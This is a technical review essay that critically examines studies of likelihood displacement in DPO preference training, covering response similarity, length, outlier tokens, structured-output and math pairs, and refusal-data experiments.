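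The most extreme case is Llama-3-8B trained to prefer "Sure" to "Yes" without prior fine-tuning. The probability of "Sure" fell from 0.99 to 0.00, and by step 25 the probability of "certain" with a leading space had risen by 0.93. By step 100 "Sure" had recovered, with a gain of 0.99 since the start in all five runs.

The DPO loss plausibly explains a rise followed by a fall. At $\beta=0.1$, the margin has to grow by 20 before the weight $c$ on the pair's gradients drops to about a quarter of its initial value. A one-word answer that starts with probability 0.1 can add at most 2.3 to its log-probability, so nearly all of that growth has to come from lowering the rejected answer's log-probability. As the hidden embedding keeps moving away from the rejected token, related tokens can overtake the chosen one.

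The experiment cannot show how often such falls happen in ordinary training, where the model sees each pair only once or a few times among thousands of others. One hundred consecutive steps on a single pair push the model much further on that pair than a normal run would.

### Sentiment labels in longer and longer sentences

Yuan and colleagues varied how much text the two responses share. They took tweets labeled as positive or negative in sentiment, such as "1 week to my Birthday!", and made the correct label the chosen response and the opposite label the rejected one. After supervised fine-tuning, they trained GPT-2 small, a much smaller model than the others, with DPO on four versions of the dataset that differ only in the wording around the label.

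| Template | Chosen response for a positive tweet | Shared words | Chosen log-probability | Cosine between the two gradients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single token | Positive | 0 of 1 | Rose | Dropped quickly, then stayed negative |
| Short suffix | Positive sentiment | 1 of 2 | Fell | Positive |
| Long suffix | Positive sentiment based on my judgement | 5 of 6 | Fell further | Positive and higher |
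| Prefix and suffix | It has a positive sentiment based on my judgement | 8 of 9 | Did not rise | Examined token by token |

The order matches their prediction that each shared token after the differing word lowers the chosen response's log-probability. But across the four templates, responses with a larger share of identical words are also longer, and a longer response has more tokens whose log-probabilities can fall. The templates therefore cannot separate the effect of similarity from that of length.

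None of the templates puts the label at the end of a long sentence, as in "Based on my judgement, the sentiment is positive". Such a template would have as much overlap as the long suffix, but no shared tokens after the label. The gradient analysis predicts that the position of the difference matters. Moving the label within a sentence of fixed length would test this directly and show whether edit distance alone can predict displacement.

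For one pair from the prefix-and-suffix template, Yuan and colleagues computed the cosine between the gradients of each token in the chosen response and each token in the rejected one. They plotted the results as a heat map, whose diagonal compares tokens in the same position. The cosine for "positive" and "negative" was below zero, while those for identical words were much higher, some close to 1.

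They conclude that the words that differ between the responses help keep the chosen response's likelihood from falling, while the identical words push it down. That conclusion fits the suffix but not the prefix. The gradients of "It has a" are identical in the two responses, so their cosine is 1 by construction, and they cancel in the gradient of the DPO loss. Only high cosines after the label are evidence of the mechanism, and even there the effect also depends on the size of the gradients.

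Yuan and colleagues report that the chosen log-probability fell in both the short-suffix and long-suffix runs, although neither run met their gradient condition for a fall. They suggest that the first-order approximation may be too loose.

Another possible reason is the influence of other pairs in the same batch. In this dataset, the same sentence is the chosen response for some tweets and the rejected response for others. An update that makes "Negative sentiment based on my judgement" more likely for a sad tweet can also make it more likely for a happy one, and so make the correct answer less likely there. Razin and colleagues analyze this case. With one-token answers, training on a second prompt usually lowers the probability of the first prompt's chosen answer if that answer is the second prompt's rejected response.

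The suffix's probability may also have had little room to rise. The same words always follow the label in each template, so if the supervised fine-tuning used the chosen responses, those words would already have had probabilities close to 1 when DPO began.

The GPT-2 experiment therefore supports the claim that the fall is larger when the responses share more text after the point where they differ, at least for these templates. It does not confirm that the gradient condition explains the fall. The cosine rose with suffix length but, according to the paper, stayed below the level at which a fall should begin.

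### Why one-word answers rose in one experiment and fell in the other

The results conflict partly because they use different measures. Yuan and colleagues tracked the log-probability of the chosen response during training and report that it increased. Razin and colleagues report the largest drop from any training step to a later one, so a chosen response whose probability rises from 0.1 to 0.99 and then falls to 0.77 counts as a drop of 0.22. When the change is measured from the start of training, most of their settings agree with the GPT-2 result.

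Yuan and colleagues prove that a one-token chosen answer always gains probability if the hidden embedding stays fixed. Razin and colleagues prove the same without assuming that the model divides its prediction evenly among several tokens. The three settings in which the chosen answer did not end with a higher probability therefore still need an explanation.

In an actual language model, training also changes the hidden embedding, so a token such as "yes" with a leading space can gain more than "Yes" and take probability from it. Whether this happens depends on the model's embeddings and on which tokens are already likely, so the same pair of words can give different results in different models.

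The fixed-embedding theorem therefore does not guarantee the rise that Yuan and colleagues saw in GPT-2 either. Under the theorem's assumptions, the cosine between the two gradients is negative from the first step, but in the experiment it became negative only as training went on. This suggests that the theorem describes later training better than the beginning. The rise was observed in one small model with one pair of labels, and is not a general property of one-word answers.

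### Single steps and similar responses outside the pair

*Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* later tested how one DPO update on a single pair affects several kinds of response. The chosen response became more likely and the rejected one less likely, while the likelihood of unrelated responses barely changed. Other responses with similar meanings also became more likely. The paper calls this "semantic spillover" and suggests that it can lead to displacement when a model trains on many examples.

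The gain after one isolated step is consistent with the Persona runs. On all three fine-tuned models, "Yes" had gained at least 0.53 on average after 5 steps of training against "No", and the falls came later or between the recorded steps. A one-step test can therefore miss displacement that builds up over a run.

The spillover result is only indirect evidence about the similarity of chosen and rejected responses. It concerns similar responses whose likelihoods rise together, whereas displacement requires that lowering the likelihood of a rejected response also lowers that of a similar chosen response. The same shared parameters could produce both effects, but the experiment did not vary the similarity of the two responses in a pair. It therefore does not show whether the chosen response's likelihood rises less, or starts to fall sooner, as the rejected response becomes more similar to it.

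## Ranking real preference data by similarity

One-word answers and sentiment templates are unlike the data people normally train on. To test whether similar pairs also cause displacement in ordinary data, Razin and colleagues ranked the pairs in two public datasets by similarity, trained on different parts of each ranking, and compared how the probability of the chosen responses changed. They tried three measures of similarity, and only their own CHES score predicted the drops in probability. But CHES depends strongly on the lengths of the two responses, and the responses in the pairs it ranks highest may not be very similar.

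### The percentile experiment

Razin and colleagues used 5,000 randomly selected training pairs from UltraFeedback and the 9,691 human-labeled pairs from AlpacaFarm. They removed pairs with an empty text or a prompt longer than 512 tokens, and truncated each prompt plus response to 512 tokens.

They computed the CHES score of every pair for OLMo-1B, Gemma-2B and Llama-3-8B. CHES is the inner product of the summed hidden embeddings of the two responses, minus the squared norm of the chosen response's sum. Computing it takes one pass over the data and no training. They sorted the pairs by score and took five subsets of 512 pairs: those with the lowest scores, those with the highest, and those around the 25th, 50th and 75th percentiles. On UltraFeedback, each subset is about a tenth of the pool.

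Finally, they trained the model on each subset separately, using DPO with $\beta=0.1$, and recorded how much the average log-probability of that subset's chosen responses changed. Each run was one pass over the subset in batches of 32, or 16 updates. They did three runs per subset and report that learning rates five times higher and two times lower gave similar results.

For comparison, they repeated the procedure with two other rankings. One used normalized edit distance, with a smaller distance counting as higher similarity. The other used the inner product of the two responses' last hidden embeddings, the vectors the model computes after reading each complete response.

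For every model, the order of the UltraFeedback subsets by CHES score exactly matched their order by how much probability the chosen responses lost. The top subsets showed severe displacement, while the chosen responses in the bottom subsets became more likely. Neither of the other measures showed this pattern. In almost all of their subsets the chosen responses gained probability, and the few falls were minor. Razin and colleagues report similar findings on AlpacaFarm, with both DPO and IPO.

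The experiment also checks a simplification in the CHES score. Razin and colleagues derived the score from a theorem about how training changes the chosen log-probability. The theorem gives each inner product of hidden embeddings its own coefficient, but CHES sets every coefficient to one. Razin and colleagues found that slightly over 69% of the coefficients were positive on average, so CHES gets the sign wrong for a substantial minority. They justify the simplification with the percentile results.

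### Why a symmetric measure could not have worked

Swapping the labels "chosen" and "rejected" doesn't change the edit distance or the inner product between two responses, but it does change the effect of training. In the earlier example with squared gradient norms of 4 and 9 and an inner product of 5, the chosen response lost 1 unit. With the labels swapped, the newly chosen response gains 4 units.

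The average of those two changes is +1.5, and the average is never negative for any pair. Averaging the first-order change, $\|g^+\|^2-\langle g^+,g^-\rangle$, with the same expression for the swapped pair gives

$$\tfrac12\,\|g^+-g^-\|^2$$

A subset with equal numbers of pairs in each orientation should therefore show a rise on average, however similar its responses are. Real datasets aren't balanced, because raters prefer some kinds of response to others. Still, the calculation plausibly explains why nearly every subset in the edit-distance and last-embedding rankings showed a rise. Similarity may have reduced the likelihood of the chosen response in individual pairs without lowering the average.

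CHES is not symmetric, because it subtracts the squared norm of the chosen response's summed embeddings but not the rejected response's. This gave it an advantage over both alternatives that is unrelated to how well each one measures similarity. A fairer comparison would have added a similar correction to the other two measures, for example by subtracting the squared norm of the chosen response's last embedding.

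### How much of the ranking is length

Razin and colleagues found that the rejected response is often longer than the chosen one in pairs with a high CHES score, and often shorter in pairs with a low score. They attribute this to the hidden embeddings of current models, which tend to have positive inner products even across different responses. For Llama-3-8B on UltraFeedback, over 99% of these inner products were positive. A longer rejected response thus adds more positive terms to the score than the chosen response's squared norm subtracts.

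To see how strong this effect could be, suppose that all the inner products had the same positive value $\mu$. With $n^+$ tokens in the chosen response and $n^-$ in the rejected one, the score would be

$$\mathrm{CHES}=\mu\,n^+\,(n^--n^+)$$

Under this assumption, the ranking would depend only on the two lengths. Razin and colleagues print examples from the ten highest-scoring and ten lowest-scoring UltraFeedback pairs, with token counts. The table shows the formula applied to four of these examples.

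| Model | Place in the CHES ranking | Chosen tokens | Rejected tokens | $n^+(n^--n^+)$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2B | Top ten | 268 | 564 | +79,000 |
| Llama-3-8B | Top ten | 210 | 425 | +45,000 |
| OLMo-1B | Bottom ten | 483 | 93 | −188,000 |
| Llama-3-8B | Bottom ten | 508 | 16 | −250,000 |

Cutting the text to 512 tokens lowers the Gemma-2B figure to roughly 62,000. For a rejected response of a given length, the formula is largest when the chosen response is half as long. In the two top-ten pairs, the chosen response has 48% and 49% as many tokens as the rejected one. The formula is lowest when the chosen response has the maximum length and the rejected one is very short. In the Llama-3-8B example, the chosen response is a full recipe for crab bisque, and the rejected one is a 16-token stub that restates the request and gives a confidence level.

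Four pairs are too few to show how well length predicts the whole ranking. The inner products are nearly always positive, but they vary, and the variation may matter more in the middle of the ranking than at the ends. However, the clearest contrast in the experiment was between the ends, with a severe fall at the top and a rise at the bottom.

Length may also be a real cause of the falls. Suppose that every response token has a gradient component in some common direction $u$, for instance because training on any answer makes answers in that style more likely. If that component dominates, then $g^+\approx n^+u$ and $g^-\approx n^-u$, and one training step changes the chosen log-probability by about

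$$\eta c\,n^+\,(n^+-n^-)\,\|u\|^2$$

This is the length formula for CHES with the opposite sign. A step pushes $n^+$ tokens up and $n^-$ tokens down, so if the rejected response is longer, all text of that kind becomes less likely, including the chosen response. The two responses need not share anything beyond the common component. CHES would then predict displacement correctly, but the practical lesson would be to balance response lengths, not to make the content more distinct.

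Razin and colleagues compared CHES with two other measures but not with length. A ranking by $n^+(n^--n^+)$ needs only the token counts and could be tested with the same procedure. Comparing how well it and CHES order the falls in the chosen responses' likelihood would show how much the hidden embeddings contribute.

They also defined a length-normalized version of the score, which divides each sum of embeddings by the number of tokens in its response. When all inner products are equal, this version is zero for every pair, so length doesn't affect it. They used it to filter refusal data but not in the percentile experiment. On the refusal pairs for Llama-3-8B-Instruct, it tended to rank pairs with two refusals or two non-refusals above pairs with one of each. With length removed, the score seems to capture similarity in the ordinary sense. Running the percentile experiment with the normalized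 score would show whether that kind of similarity also predicts displacement on UltraFeedback.

Training on each subset separately may also exaggerate the effect. In the top subset, where the rejected response is often longer, most updates push the common component in the same direction and reinforce each other. Mixing in pairs with a longer chosen response would partly cancel these updates. The experiment therefore measures the effect of training on a subset alone, which may differ from that subset's effect in an ordinary run. Training on the whole dataset and then checking which chosen responses had become less likely would measure the latter more directly.

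### Does the result contradict the claim about edit distance?

Pal and colleagues showed in controlled settings that pairs with a small edit distance can cause displacement. Razin and colleagues accept that finding and conclude only that edit distance is not a useful indicator in more general settings. The two results are compatible if ordinary datasets contain few near-identical pairs.

That seems likely for UltraFeedback, where different models wrote the responses to each prompt. Two models rarely produce the same answer with only a word or two changed. In the printed example that requests a six-week workout routine, both responses open with nearly the same sentence but then list different exercises in different formats. Razin and colleagues do not report the distribution of edit distances with their results. Their most similar subset is the 512 pairs with the smallest distances, however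 large those distances are. If the closest tenth of UltraFeedback still differs in half its words, the experiment did not test the kind of pairs that Pal and colleagues had in mind.

The CHES ranking did not test near-identical pairs either. Two identical responses have the same summed embedding, so the inner product equals the squared norm and the score is zero. A pair that differs in one word should also score close to zero, as long as the change barely affects the later embeddings. The score is well above zero only when the rejected response's summed embedding extends well past the chosen response's in the chosen response's direction, which happens most easily when the rejected response is longer. If a dataset has many pairs with a longer rejected response, its near-identical pairs end up somewhere in the middle of the ranking.

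The highest-scoring pairs can't be near-identical if their lengths differ as much as in the examples. Turning 210 tokens into 425 takes at least 215 insertions, so the edit distance divided by the length of the longer response is at least about 0.5. Pairs with a very small edit distance must have nearly equal lengths. Edit distance and CHES therefore select largely different pairs as the most similar, so the failure of one and the success of the other are evidence about different kinds of similarity.

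A histogram of edit distances, which requires only the text, would make the comparison more informative. Adding minimally edited pairs, either to the pool or as a sixth training subset, would also help by ensuring that the smallest distances in the ranking are actually small.

### Evidence from outside the original group

All the CHES results described here come from the researchers who proposed the score. Later work has built on their result, but the experiments below do not independently test it.

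*A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* cites CHES as part of its motivation but sorts UltraFeedback by a different measure. It calls a pair noisy if the reference model's log-probabilities for the two responses differ by at most 3. This rule compares only the totals, so two unrelated answers with log-probabilities of −300 and −301 count as noisy, while two paraphrases with −300 and −310 do not. Because log-probabilities are sums over tokens, the rule also tends to select pairs of similar length, and the length formula gives such pairs values near zero.

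Leaving the noisy pairs out of DPO training made little difference to answer quality. On AlpacaEval 2, a benchmark in which another model compares answers, the length-controlled win rate went from 24.14% to 23.89% for Mistral-7B-Instruct and from 32.59% to 32.92% for Llama-3-8B-Instruct. The paper concludes that the difference in log-probability is an imperfect proxy for how ambiguous a pair is. The benchmark doesn't measure changes in the chosen log-probability, so these results don't show whether the noisy pairs caused displacement.

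### Outlier tokens within a response

Ranking pairs treats each response as a single unit, but a response's log-probability is a sum over tokens, and a few of them can dominate it. In *Normalized Rewards for Preference Optimization*, Im, Danieli and colleagues (2026) examined where within responses the log-probability falls. They trained Mistral-7B-Instruct, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and OLMo-7B-SFT on UltraFeedback for one epoch, then compared each token's log-probability under the trained and reference models.

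When Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct was trained with DPO, the log-probabilities of most tokens changed by less than 2.5 in either direction. But the largest single fall within a response was typically around 10, which alone is enough to make the whole response about 22,000 times less likely.

Im and colleagues counted the outliers for the other two models. Their counts are consistent with defining an outlier as a token whose log-probability fell by more than 2 and whose fall was among the largest 5%. The last column of the table shows the outliers' total fall divided by the net fall of all tokens. N-DPO is the paper's modified version of DPO.

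| Model | Loss | Average change, all tokens | Outliers | Average change, outliers | Outliers' share of the net fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | DPO | −0.30 | 4.9% | −4.09 | 68% |
| Mistral-7B | N-DPO | −0.48 | 5.0% | −6.02 | 63% |
| Mistral-7B | SimPO | −0.93 | 5.0% | −9.51 | 51% |
| OLMo-7B | DPO | −0.16 | 1.8% | −5.90 | 68% |
| OLMo-7B | N-DPO | −0.38 | 5.0% | −4.55 | 60% |
| OLMo-7B | SimPO | −0.06 | 0.8% | −4.13 | 54% |

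These shares make the fall look more concentrated than it is, because outliers all fell by definition, while rises among the remaining tokens cancel some of the falls. If the changes for Mistral-7B under DPO followed a bell curve with the same average and spread, the tokens below −2 would account for about 44% of the net fall. The observed share is 68%, so a few tokens do fall unusually far. The other 95% of tokens also fell by 0.10 on average, which lowers the log-probability of a 300-token response by about 28.

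The most common outliers for Mistral-7B under DPO were full stops, newlines and the word "the". All three are common in any text, and Im and colleagues do not compare the counts with how often each token occurs in the data. The counts also combine tokens from chosen and rejected responses, so the shares may not apply to chosen responses alone.

Their explanation, which builds on a 2025 paper by Yoon and colleagues about a method called ConfPO, is that tokens with a low probability dominate the gradient. In this explanation, the gradient is a derivative divided by a probability. The derivative shrinks along with the probability, so the earlier objection to *InfoPO* applies here too. A weaker version of the argument holds. With two possible tokens, the gradient for one with probability 0.01 is 99 times as long as the gradient for one with probability 0.99. Most tokens in a fluent response are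 easy to predict and contribute very little, so a few unlikely ones can determine much of the update.

This weaker version is relevant to the CHES score. In the theorem behind CHES, the coefficient for two positions is close to zero if the model already predicts either token with near certainty, so unlikely tokens tend to count for more. CHES sets all coefficients to one, which gives a predictable comma the same weight as an outlier. If a small minority of tokens accounts for most of the fall, a score that kept the coefficients might predict displacement better. Longer responses probably also contain more outliers, which would be another way for length to affect the result.

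The outlier account is compatible with the similarity account, because it concerns which tokens lose probability, while the similarity account concerns which pairs are affected. Im and colleagues mention similarity between the two responses as one of several hypotheses but do not measure it. Someone could use their data to connect the two accounts by checking whether outliers are more common in high-scoring pairs, or among tokens that occur in both responses.

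N-DPO is meant to stop the outliers from falling so far. It averages the log-probabilities over the length of each response and adds a penalty that keeps the combined length-normalized probability of the two responses close to its starting value. On Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the largest falls within responses became smaller and the likelihood of the chosen responses stayed about the same during training. In the table, however, the outliers on Mistral-7B fell further under N-DPO than under DPO, and on OLMo-7B they fell less far but there were nearly three times as many. Im and colleagues chose the settings for each method separately, and N-DPO's learning rate was about three times DPO's on both models, which may account for some of the difference.

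## Near-identical pairs in mathematics, reasoning and structured output

UltraFeedback probably contains few pairs that differ in only a word or two. Such pairs are common in mathematics and structured output, where a single token can decide whether an answer is correct. Two solutions may be identical except that one computes 17 × 6 as 102 and the other as 112. Two JSON records may differ in only one label.

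*As Simple as Fine-tuning* (2024), which proposes an alternative to the DPO loss, attributes the similarity of responses in mathematical pairs to the way preference data is usually built. Trainers sample several responses to each problem, score them, and pair the highest-scoring response with the lowest-scoring one. In mathematical datasets, this often produces many highly similar pairs, some of which differ in a single token.

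The gradient analysis predicts different effects for a pair depending on how it was made. Suppose a correct solution reads "17 × 6 = 102, and adding 8 gives 110". If a trainer creates the rejected solution by changing only 102 to 112, "110" no longer follows from the text before it. A competent model then gives "110" a higher probability in the chosen solution, which is the condition under which a shared suffix lowers the chosen response's likelihood. If a model made the mistake itself, it would probably go on to write 120, so the final numbers would differ too. In JSON, swapping one label in the third of ten records may hardly change the probabilities the model assigns to the seven records after it. That shared suffix should then do little harm, however small the edit distance.

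### The edit-distance claim

Pal and colleagues made the claim about small edit distances in 2024. *New Desiderata for Direct Preference Optimization* (Hu, He and Wipf, 2024) reports that Pal and colleagues observed that DPO can reduce accuracy on such data, and that their method, DPO-Positive (DPOP), adds a term to the loss to keep the log-likelihood high in those cases. *As Simple as Fine-tuning* instead says they removed the close pairs from the dataset. Hu and colleagues' account is more likely to be right, since *TAB-PO* also treats DPOP as a loss and uses it as a baseline.

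The chosen response's likelihood can fall without any loss of accuracy, in which case the displacement is benign. Accuracy can also drop because the model learned something unintended from the pairs, such as stopping its reasoning early.

*As Simple as Fine-tuning* attributes the difficulty with close pairs to the size of $\beta$. Suppose two solutions differ only in their last token, and the model initially gives each candidate a probability of 0.5. If training raises the correct token's probability to 0.95 and lowers the other's to 0.05, the margin grows by 2.9. At $\beta=0.1$, this reduces the weight $c$ on the pair's gradients by only about 15%, so training continues to push the margin wider. If two solutions differ in 200 tokens, a change of only 0.1 per token can widen the margin by 20, which reduces the weight by about three quarters. A larger $\beta$ would end the updates on close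 pairs sooner, but it could also leave the model undertrained on pairs with less overlap.

As in the gradient analysis, this explains why close pairs keep contributing to the updates, but not which way the chosen response moves.

*Uncertainty-Penalized Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) argues that DPO updates strongly when the chosen response has not gained on the rejected one relative to the reference model, or when both responses have a low probability, and that similar pairs may meet both conditions. The first point agrees with the calculation above. The second is weaker, because $c$ depends only on the margin.

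Near-identical pairs may also be the most instructive. *DCRM* (2025) proposes a measure of pair quality that rises with the reward margin between the two responses and falls with their edit distance and with the gap between their log-probabilities under the reference model. The reasoning is that in a close pair with a large reward margin, most of the differences are ones the model should learn. A correct solution paired with a copy containing one wrong number fits this description almost perfectly, but it is also the kind of pair that worried Pal and colleagues. Both views can hold if such a pair shows clearly what the model should learn but DPO is a poor way to learn it, which is the premise of *TAB-PO*.

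### Pairs that differ in one JSON field

*TAB-PO* trains models to extract information from text and write it as JSON. For PV-Miner, the model reads messages between patients and clinicians, assigns each relevant passage a code and a finer sub-code, and marks the words that justify the codes. For SciERC, it reads scientific text and finds entities, the relations between them, and mentions that refer to the same thing. The paper applies supervised fine-tuning and then preference training to six Llama and Qwen models with 1.5 to 70 billion parameters.

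The chosen response is always the annotators' correct output. Experts based 40% of the pairs on ambiguities they had met while reviewing annotations. For the other 60%, the researchers ran the fine-tuned model on held-out examples and counted how often it mistook each label for another. They then inserted these mistakes into correct outputs, favouring the labels the model confused most often. Other rejected responses omit a record, add a spurious one, or change a link between records. All of them are valid JSON, so only the content is wrong. The tokens that encode the scored decisions make up about 20% of the outputs in PV-Miner and 13% in SciERC.

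**Dilution and erosion.** The paper attributes DPO's difficulties with such pairs to two effects, the first of which it calls gradient dilution. Once the responses have diverged, the gradients of identical commas and field names need not cancel, so part of each update goes into formatting instead of the label that decides whether the output is correct.

Token counts overstate how much of the update formatting absorbs, because easily predicted tokens such as commas have very small gradients. The gradients of a comma in the two responses also partly cancel if the contexts are similar. Whether formatting absorbs much of the update therefore has to be measured.

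The paper calls the other effect preferred-token erosion, which is likelihood displacement at the level of a single token. One chosen token becomes less likely while the margin grows. It can happen in any pair, similar or not. In a pair that differs by one swapped label, the loss directly raises the probability of the correct label. Labels in later records, which both responses share, are more exposed to erosion.

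**The token barrier.** The proposed remedy adds a supervised term to the DPO loss, but only for chosen tokens that the model currently gives a probability below a threshold $\tau$. If $G$ is the set of these tokens, the added term is

$$\lambda\,\frac{1}{|G|}\sum_{t\in G}-\ln\pi_\theta\big(y^+_t\mid x,\,y^+_{<t}\big)$$

It is zero when $G$ is empty. The main settings in the ablation study are $\tau=0.87$, $\lambda=0.5$ and $\beta=0.5$. The barrier also covers uncertain tokens in the shared prefix, for which DPO gives no direct signal.

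The barrier term is an average, so the tokens in $G$ share the weight $\lambda$, and each receives less when erosion is widespread. At the start of training, DPO weights every token's gradient by $\beta/2=0.25$. The barrier adds 0.5 to the weight of a single uncertain token, twice the DPO weight, but adds 0.025 to each of twenty uncertain tokens.

For the diagnostics, the researchers sorted tokens into those that encode scored decisions, those that are JSON punctuation, and other formatting such as field names. During training with the barrier, the share of tokens below the threshold was highest among the decision tokens, especially early on, and low among the field names. A visible part of the DPO variants' gradient went to punctuation and formatting, and training with the barrier shifted more of the gradient to the decision tokens. The margin kept growing during training with the barrier.

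These results support the dilution account, but they don't show erosion under DPO. Decision tokens would fall below the threshold early in training even without erosion, since they are the tokens the fine-tuned model was least sure of. A direct test would need the same curve for plain DPO, to show whether more decision tokens drop below 0.87 as training goes on. The diagnostics track gate activity, gradient shares and the margin, but not the chosen response's log-probability, and the main results concern accuracy, so the evidence for displacement on these pairs is indirect.

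The table shows the change in F1 from the supervised model, averaged across the six models and calculated from the paper's scores. F1 is the harmonic mean of the share of the model's answers that are correct and the share of correct answers that it found, on a scale from 0 to 100.

| Loss | PV-Miner, code | PV-Miner, sub-code | SciERC, relations | SciERC, coreference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | −0.6 | +0.4 | +0.6 | +1.5 |
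| DPOP | −0.3 | +0.8 | +1.4 | +2.1 |
| IPO | −42.3 | −44.4 | +0.6 | +1.7 |
| DPO with token barrier | +4.5 | +6.2 | +7.9 | +10.1 |

The barrier version beat the best of the six other losses in 39 of 42 comparisons, including those on the two measures of span accuracy and the one for entities. Each score is an average over three random seeds.

Plain DPO did not collapse, even though the researchers made the pairs hard to tell apart. Its largest loss on these four measures was 5.1 points, on PV-Miner codes for Qwen2.5-1.5B, and on average the models learned little from it. This fits the prediction that a shared JSON suffix does limited harm. DPOP, which Pal and colleagues designed for close pairs, was only 0.3 to 0.8 points better than DPO on average. IPO failed badly on PV-Miner but not on SciERC, and the pairs in both tasks are close, so closeness alone can't explain the failure.

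It is less clear why the barrier helped so much. It amounts to more supervised training on the tokens the model finds hardest, which might improve F1 without any preference loss. The ablation study on Llama-3.2-3B has no run with the barrier alone. Increasing $\lambda$ from 0.5 to 2 raised the sub-code score by 2.7 points, which suggests that the supervised part accounts for much of the gain on PV-Miner.

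Another ablation lowered $\tau$ to 0.25, so that the barrier acted only on very unlikely tokens. The sub-code score fell from 78.1 to 48.6, well below the 70.7 that plain DPO scored on the same model. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that the barrier simply repairs DPO, because a weaker barrier should then score between plain DPO and the full method. The two runs may have used different settings, such as different values of $\beta$. The low threshold may also have caused instability by concentrating the whole weight $\lambda$ on a few very unlikely tokens.

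The ablations also indirectly varied how similar the responses were, because omitting a whole record changes many more tokens than swapping a label. On PV-Miner, the code score was 80.8 for pairs with an omitted record, 80.0 for pairs with an extra record, and 80.5 for pairs with swapped labels. The size of the edit made almost no difference to accuracy, but all three runs included the barrier, which might have hidden a difference that would appear under plain DPO.

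### Short reasoning chains chosen over long ones

Preference training can teach reasoning models to write shorter chains of intermediate steps before they answer. Trainers make the shorter correct solution the chosen response and a longer one the rejected response. Pan, Yu and colleagues (2026) report in *ChainPrune* that DPO on such pairs damages reasoning, and they attribute the damage to the narrow range of the data and the small edit distance between the two responses.

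They sampled 16 solutions to each of 9,967 problems from the MATH dataset. In their reproduction of a recipe from the Kimi 1.5 report, the chosen response is the shortest correct solution, and the rejected response is either a correct solution at least 1.5 times as long or a longer incorrect one. The table shows results for a 7-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1. These include a version of DPO with a supervised term on the whole chosen response. The last column gives the average length of correct answers.

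| Training | AIME 2024, % correct | MATH500, % correct | MATH500, tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 54.8 | 92.4 | 3,709 |
| Supervised, on the chosen responses | 54.4 | 90.8 | 1,891 |
| DPO | 51.3 | 90.4 | 2,777 |
| DPO with supervised term | 55.8 | 92.8 | 2,373 |

The combined loss did better than either DPO or the supervised loss alone, as one would expect if DPO lowered the likelihood of good solutions and the supervised term restored it. Shorter answers alone do not explain the drops in accuracy on MATH500, since the model trained with the combined loss wrote shorter answers than the DPO model and got more of them right.

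The differences are small, however. The 2.4-point gap between the two DPO versions on MATH500 is 12 problems out of 500. Pan and colleagues describe their results as averages over 16 runs, but every MATH500 score corresponds to a whole number of problems, as a single run would give. Chance could produce this gap. The AIME scores do look like averages over 16 runs, but the test has only 30 problems.

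DPO hurt programming performance much more. On LiveCodeBench, the same 7-billion-parameter model solved 17.0% of the problems after DPO, down from 31.3% before training, and its correct answers were half as long. Supervised training on the chosen responses gave 33.4%. The 1.5-billion-parameter model scored 14.6% both before and after DPO. There is no result on code for the combined loss with the same pairs, so displacement may not be the cause. The 7-billion-parameter model might have learned from mathematics to stop early, which would hurt it on problems that need longer reasoning.

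Unlike in the JSON experiments, Pan and colleagues also tracked log-probabilities, following 1,000 pairs during DPO training. Both responses became less likely in 75.4% of cases, both became more likely in 21.2%, and the chosen response rose while the rejected one fell in only 3.4%. Displacement was therefore common on these pairs, but the figures do not show how large the changes were or whether displacement was more common in more similar pairs.

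**Similarity or length.** Pairs with two correct solutions can't have very small edit distances. If the rejected solution is at least 1.5 times as long as the chosen one, at least a third of its tokens have no counterpart there, so the edit distance divided by the longer length is at least 0.33. Pan and colleagues do not report the distances, but their printed examples show similar content. In one, both solutions work out the meat needed per hamburger and multiply it by 24, in much the same words.

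The difference in response length also predicts this fall, for the same reason as in the CHES ranking. When the rejected response is longer, each DPO step pushes down more tokens than it pushes up. The chosen response is shorter in every pair in this dataset, so no pairs have the opposite effect.

The SimPO results partly test whether length explains why the likelihoods of the two responses move together, because SimPO's division by length would cancel a gradient component that grows in proportion to length. If length were the whole explanation, the likelihoods should mostly have stopped moving together. They still moved together in 85.6% of cases, down from 96.6% with DPO, so something else also contributed, possibly the responses' similar content or the influence of other pairs in the batch. The 85.6% includes pairs in which both responses became more likely, so the figure alone does not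 show how often the chosen response became less likely.

Pan and colleagues also varied the length of the chosen response, using the shortest, fifth-shortest or tenth-shortest solution. Training on shorter responses made the model's answers shorter, while accuracy on MATH500 stayed between 92.0% and 93.0%. The run with the shortest responses has the same scores as their full method, which includes the supervised term, so the other runs probably used that term too. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about how length affects plain DPO.

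Pairs of equal length that differ in one altered number would help test whether length or similarity explains the fall in the chosen response's likelihood. If length explains it, the likelihood should not fall for these pairs, because each step pushes as many tokens up as down. If similarity explains it, the likelihood should fall when a long stretch of shared text follows the altered number and the model assigns that text a lower probability after the mistake.

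## Filtering and reweighting pairs by similarity

If similar pairs cause likelihood displacement, removing them from the training data should prevent it. Razin and colleagues tested this on data meant to teach models to refuse unsafe requests. Filtering worked, but only when they discarded at least 85% of the pairs. A later method, ComPO, keeps similar pairs but updates the model on them differently. Other studies select pairs by difficulty, which is easy to confuse with similarity, and two of them recommend opposite choices.

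### The refusal experiment

Razin and colleagues took unsafe prompts from SORRY-Bench, a benchmark of requests that a model should refuse. They sampled two responses to each prompt from the model they were about to train, and a judge model labelled each as a refusal or a non-refusal. If the labels differed, the refusal became the chosen response. Otherwise, a reward model called PairRM picked the chosen response, though picking at random gave similar results. They trained Gemma-2B-IT and Llama-3-8B-Instruct with DPO on 85% of the pairs and kept the rest for testing.

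The training was meant only to make the models refuse, but both refused less often afterward. On the training prompts, Llama's refusal rate fell from 74.4% to 33.4%, and Gemma's fell from 80.5% to 54.8%. The rates fell similarly on the test prompts, and the chosen responses became less probable.

Few of the pairs showed the model a refusal next to a non-refusal. More than 70% contained two refusals, and the refusal rates give a rough idea of the rest. Suppose the sampled responses were refusals as often as the models refused before training. The refusal rate then equals the share of pairs with two refusals plus half the share with one of each, which leaves these ranges:

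| Model | Two refusals | One of each | Two non-refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2B-IT | 70–80% | at most 21% | 9–20% |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 70–74% | at most 9% | 21–26% |

In at least a fifth of Llama's pairs, the chosen response probably complied with the unsafe request. Razin and colleagues also trained on only the pairs with two refusals and, separately, on only the pairs with none. In both cases the chosen responses became less likely and the refusal rate fell as it had on the full data.

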